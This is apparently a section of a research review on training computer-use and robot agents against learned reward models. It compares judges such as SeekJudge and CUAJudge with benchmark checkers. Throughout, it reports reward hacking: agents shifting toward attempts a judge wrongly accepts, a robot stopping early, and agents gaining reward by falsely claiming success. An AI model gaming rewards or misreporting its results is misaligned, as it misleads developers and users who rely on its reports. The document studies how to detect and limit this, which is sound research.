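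Occasional correct verdicts may help more. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and an accurate one. Using the accurate checker in one step out of ten prevented most of the harm from errors that had caused a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models in most cases kept using the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

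## What happens when agents are trained against learned reward models?

Several teams have trained computer-use agents on a learned reward model and then tested them without relying on that model. Most of the agents improved, and in one comparison they did better than agents trained on the benchmark's own checkers. But in some runs the reward rose much faster than real success, and in a robotics experiment the agent never succeeded.

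### SeekJudge against OSWorld's checkers

Wan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on OSWorld tasks in three domains: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system itself. Each domain had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks. For every agent and domain they ran GRPO with four different rewards, one from OSWorld's checkers and three from reward models. The checkers also scored all the tests, which should favor agents trained on them. The table gives average success over the three domains:

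| Reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |

On the test tasks, the two agents scored an average of 3.3 points higher when trained with SeekJudge than when trained with the checkers' reward. Wan and colleagues estimate the standard error at 1.15 points, so the difference is about 2.9 standard errors. However, they estimated the variation between runs from only three pairs of repeated runs. The difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a test that accounts for so few pairs.

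Most of the lead comes from UI-TARS, where SeekJudge did better in all three domains. With Qwen3-VL, the lead was 1.5 points, less than its standard error of about 1.6, and the checkers' reward did better on operating-system tasks. The test set had only 58 tasks, and a different selection might have changed the ranking. The experiment is good evidence that a learned reward can match the checkers' reward in this setting, and weaker evidence that it can do better.

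SeekJudge depended partly on checkers, because Wan and colleagues had calibrated its score on about 1,000 checker-labeled attempts. When they repeated the UI-TARS run in Impress with a version calibrated on benchmark data instead, test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the original version and 30.4% for the checkers' reward. The new version still depended slightly on checkers, because some of the benchmark labels came from OSWorld's checkers.

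### Why might a checker's reward generalize worse?

The checkers' reward produced the highest success on the training tasks but not on new ones, which suggests overfitting. UI-TARS solved 46.6% of the training tasks when trained with the checkers' reward and only 17.6% with OS-Themis, yet the two versions did equally well on the test tasks. Each run had 75 training steps with eight tasks per step, so each Chrome task came up about 26 times and each operating-system task 50 times. With that much repetition, an agent can learn the particular result that each checker tests for.

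A learned reward model may also encourage habits that are useful in other tasks. SeekJudge rates every attempt on the same dimensions, including how reliable the evidence for success is, which could favor agents that make their results visible. A programmatic checker, by contrast, rewards any attempt that reaches the right final state, even by luck. No experiment has yet tested whether this difference explains SeekJudge's lead. Hu and colleagues caution that even rewards computed from verifiable evidence may be incomplete or open to gaming.

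SeekJudge's finer scores are probably not the main reason it led to better results than the checkers' reward. When UI-TARS trained in Impress with only yes-or-no rewards from SeekJudge, it still reached 35.9% test success, about five points higher than with the checkers' reward.

The length of training may also matter. The reported test success is an average over five checkpoints, which favors a reward that helps early. SeekJudge led at all five, but test success with the checkers' reward rose steadily, so a longer run might have closed the gap. The steady rise is also evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation, because an overfitted agent's test success would normally level off or fall.

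### Scoring every attempt twice

To measure reward hacking, Wan and colleagues scored every training attempt by Qwen3-VL with both the reward model and OSWorld's checker. The table shows how the two pass rates changed over the 75 training steps, in percentage points:

| Reward | Change in judged pass rate | Change in checked pass rate | Judged minus checked, start | Judged minus checked, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
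| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

If CUAJudge's error rates had stayed the same, its pass rate would have changed by Youden's index times the change in true success. That index is never more than 1, so the judged pass rate could not have risen more than the checked rate did. The other 25 points of the rise must come from a change in the error rates, as the agent shifted toward attempts that CUAJudge accepts whether or not the checker does. By the end, at least 17.7% of all attempts passed CUAJudge but failed the checker.

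CUAJudge had started out stricter than the checkers, so a low pass rate at the beginning of training is no guarantee against reward hacking.

With SeekJudge, the checkers did not confirm 4.2 points of the rise, about a third of it. With OS-Themis, they did not confirm 2.9 points, a slightly larger share of a much smaller rise. OS-Themis stayed stricter than the checkers throughout, and the agent learned little from it. A small gap between the two pass rates can therefore mean that the agent has learned little, good or bad.

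Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real success, since OSWorld's checkers sometimes reject valid work. These errors are unlikely to explain a 25-point shift, because the checkers would have to reject a rapidly growing share of good attempts.

### What can inspection by hand detect?

Training went better for ByteDance's UI-TARS-2, which scored its own attempts at open-ended web tasks. Rewards rose steadily during training, and according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, manual inspection found no substantial signs of reward hacking.

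Reinforcement learning also raised the model's success rate from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. Checkers score both benchmarks, so these results don't depend on the model's scores for its own work. The gains don't all come from training on self-scored tasks, because ByteDance trained separate versions of the model on games, on questions with reference answers and on open-ended tasks, then merged them by averaging their weights.

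UI-TARS-2 improved even though its reward model had a relatively high rate of false successes. ByteDance argues that a failed attempt can contain many correct steps, and that rewarding those steps helps more than rewarding the wrong ones hurts. This is plausible when the wrong steps vary from one attempt to the next. But correct steps already earn rewards in successful attempts, so a false success mainly adds a reward for the mistake. If the mistake is usually the same one, such as stopping early, the agent will learn it.

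People who inspect attempts by hand can notice an unexpected trick on any task, even one without a checker, and can distinguish an exploit from valid work that a checker would have rejected. Gradual changes are harder for them to detect. Suppose someone reads 100 attempts from the start of training and 100 from the end, and the share of wrongly accepted attempts has risen from 8% to 12%, roughly the shift seen with SeekJudge. The standard error of that difference is about four points, so the reader couldn't distinguish the rise from chance.

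A shift as large as CUAJudge's should be obvious to a reader who recognizes the failures. But failures that get past a judge tend to look like successes, and human annotators often disagree about such cases.

Scoring every attempt with a checker reveals much smaller changes than ByteDance's inspection could, but it can't be done on the open-ended tasks for which ByteDance needed a reward model. The inspection is therefore good evidence against blatant reward hacking, but it could have missed a shift of a few points.

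### Results on phones and live websites

Li and colleagues tested OS-Themis as a reward for phone agents. They trained two models with GRPO on 96 generated tasks and measured success on AndroidWorld. For comparison, they used ZeroGUI's prompt and the trained judge from SEAgent, an open-source project:

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
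| SEAgent's judge | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI, using a 235B model | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, using an 8B model | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, using a 235B model | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Training on each reward improved performance, and OS-Themis produced the largest gain. One percentage point on AndroidWorld is about one task, so some of these gaps could be chance. In a larger run with 1,024 training tasks, the 4B agent reached 55.6%, a gain of about 12 tasks. These results show that training with OS-Themis works, but Li and colleagues did not train an agent on a checker's reward for comparison.

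Benchmark accuracy predicted these results poorly. On OmniGUIRewardBench, OS-Themis with the 8B model has 86.3% precision and 69.4% recall, while ZeroGUI's prompt with the 235B model has 85.5% and 70.9%. Despite these nearly identical scores, agents trained with OS-Themis scored 4.8 and 1.7 points higher. If this difference is not due to chance, the kind of errors a judge makes matters as well as how many it makes.

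Li and colleagues also used OS-Themis to select data for fine-tuning. From 15,110 attempts agents had made on their own, they kept the ones OS-Themis accepted. Fine-tuning on these raised success by 6.9 points for the 4B model and 5.0 points for the 8B model, while fine-tuning on all 15,110 made both models worse.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B agent on about 2,200 tasks on live websites, where no checker is available. The agent's average success rate on three web benchmarks was 52.0% after fine-tuning. Training with GPT-4.1 as the judge then raised it to 68.4%, while training with an 8B judge that had learned to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts raised it to 68.3%. The agent trained with the smaller judge scored 5.2 points lower than the other on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks.

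When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it first, the agent earned higher rewards during training but did much worse in evaluation. They describe this as clear reward hacking.

These results are harder to interpret than those from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, because model judges also score the web benchmarks. A comparison like this can show that an agent has learned to exploit Qwen's mistakes, but not that it has learned to exploit mistakes GPT-4.1 shares with the benchmarks' judges.

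### Rising reward without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. A general vision-language model provided the reward by checking whether each attempt had succeeded. It often marked an attempt as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five runs, the reward from the model rose, but the robot never completed the task.

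Gumbsch and colleagues fixed the judge by rewriting its instruction. They cut three successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments, so that most of the clips showed unfinished work. A second model then looked at the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposed a more precise instruction, such as one that described where the object had to end up. They kept a new instruction only if it improved the score

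TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The score puts almost all the weight on avoiding false successes. This carries an obvious risk, since an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 and a perfect one scores only 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

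In a task where the robot moves a can, the new instruction cut the judge's false-positive rate on the clips from 26.1% to 0%, but it also cut the share of successes the judge accepted from 100% to 68.8%. Youden's index fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, yet the robot learned the task much better. The old false positives were systematic, so a robot could learn to stop before finishing, at the point where the judge already accepted the attempt.

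The method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success test. However, the clips are an easier test than training because they all come from successful demonstrations, with none of the failures a learning robot produces.

### Ways to limit reward hacking

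Gumbsch and colleagues' results support using stricter criteria for accepting an attempt as successful, which Li and colleagues also recommend. But a reward model can be too strict. On OSWorld, OS-Themis rejected so many attempts that UI-TARS solved fewer than half as many training tasks as it did with any other reward.

Another remedy is to train the judge on the agent's own attempts, so it learns from the mistakes the agent makes. The judge in *OpenWebRL* learned from 12,500 attempts collected online, and it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 further attempts from different stages of training. The agent trained with this judge showed none of the reward hacking that the untrained judge had caused.

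This supports the remedy but doesn't show that it caused the improvement. The judge was trained on the right kind of attempts, but also on a stronger model's verdicts, and either could explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues also trained the judge only once. A developer could retrain it periodically as the agent changes, but the new labels would have to come from a source that the agent has not learned to mislead. If GPT-4.1 supplied them every time, the judge would keep learning GPT-4.1's mistakes.

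Audits can reveal when a reward has stopped working. During training, Li and colleagues tested their agents on 64 separate tasks, scoring them mainly with checkers and using the reward model's scores only as a secondary signal. If checked success falls while the reward keeps rising, a developer can stop training and return to an earlier version of the agent. This would have helped in Wan and colleagues' experiment, where agents trained with CUAJudge or OS-Themis had lower average test success at the end of training than after the first 15 steps. Such audits can miss an agent that behaves well on tasks with checkers but exploits the reward model on tasks without them.

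When a task has no checker, people have to do the audit. OSReward's annotators needed about 14 minutes to read an attempt once, and at that rate 100 attempts would take about 23 hours. It makes sense to audit attempts that the reward model accepted, since they include all its false successes. Auditors should also reach their own verdict before seeing the reward model's output, because the annotators who read the Universal Verifier's reasons mostly moved toward its verdicts.

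An audit can also supply occasional correct rewards, which limited the damage in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. None of the computer-use experiments described here used this method. Li and colleagues warn that agents may find screens that trigger high scores without real success, and recommend that people check what an agent has learned before deploying it.

### When claiming success pays

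This kind of reward hacking also makes agents harder for people to supervise. Because judges tend to believe the agent's account, an agent trained on their verdicts can get more reward by reporting success convincingly, whether or not it has succeeded. Users often rely on the same report, since few will go through 50 screenshots to check it. Developers can be misled too, since without a checker the CUAJudge run would have looked like a 30-point improvement.

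As with SmartSnap's reward, an agent that has failed gains nothing by admitting it. OSReward's judges accepted failures at an average rate of 23%. If a false claim of success has that chance of passing, the penalty for a caught false claim would have to be at least 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, times the reward for success to make admitting failure the better choice. The penalty would have to grow as the agent became more convincing. At a 50% chance of passing, it would have to equal the full reward.

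SeekJudge has a penalty of this kind, but in a 30-step attempt it lowers the total reward by only 0.01, as much as one wrong click. The penalty also doesn't apply when an earlier wrong action caused the failure. For example, an agent that typed the wrong speaker notes and then reported success would lose points only for the typing.

None of these experiments measured whether agents made more false claims as training went on. A simple test would be to count how many failed attempts end with a claim of success, before and after training. An increase would show that the reward had made the agent's reports less trustworthy, even if its success rate had also improved.

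### What the verdicts cost

A reward model has to judge every attempt, so small costs add up. Sun and colleagues describe a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, which requires 51,200 verdicts. At the average cost per trajectory on OSReward, the total would be:

| Judge | Cost of 51,200 verdicts | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $4,000 | 7.8 cents |
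| GPT-5.5 | about $2,300 | 4.5 cents |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | about $68 | 0.13 cents |

A developer who runs OS-Shepherd on its own hardware pays only for computing time. Yang and colleagues report a similar saving on the web, where 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 cost about $545 per run, or 1.3 cents each. Using their 8B judge instead removed that expense with almost no change in average success.

A company can afford one run with a frontier judge, but developers usually need many runs to compare settings. A cheap judge can also leave money for audits. At these prices, a developer could score all 51,200 attempts with OS-Shepherd and have Claude Opus 4.8 score 1,000 of them again for less than $150 in total. The second judge would miss errors that both models share, but it could show whether their disagreement is growing.

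Judging also slows training, which has to wait for the verdict. SeekJudge shortens the wait by describing earlier steps while the agent is still working. The training program sends each screenshot and action to a separate reward server as soon as it is available, so only the final questions and the verdict remain when the agent finishes.

This cut the average time for one round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds, or about 17%. The reduction was 24% in Chrome and about 13% in the other two domains. Other judges can use the same approach for any work that doesn't depend on later steps. CUAJudge, for example, could pick out important information from early screenshots while the agent is still working. But a verifier that operates the computer itself has to wait until the agent has stopped.
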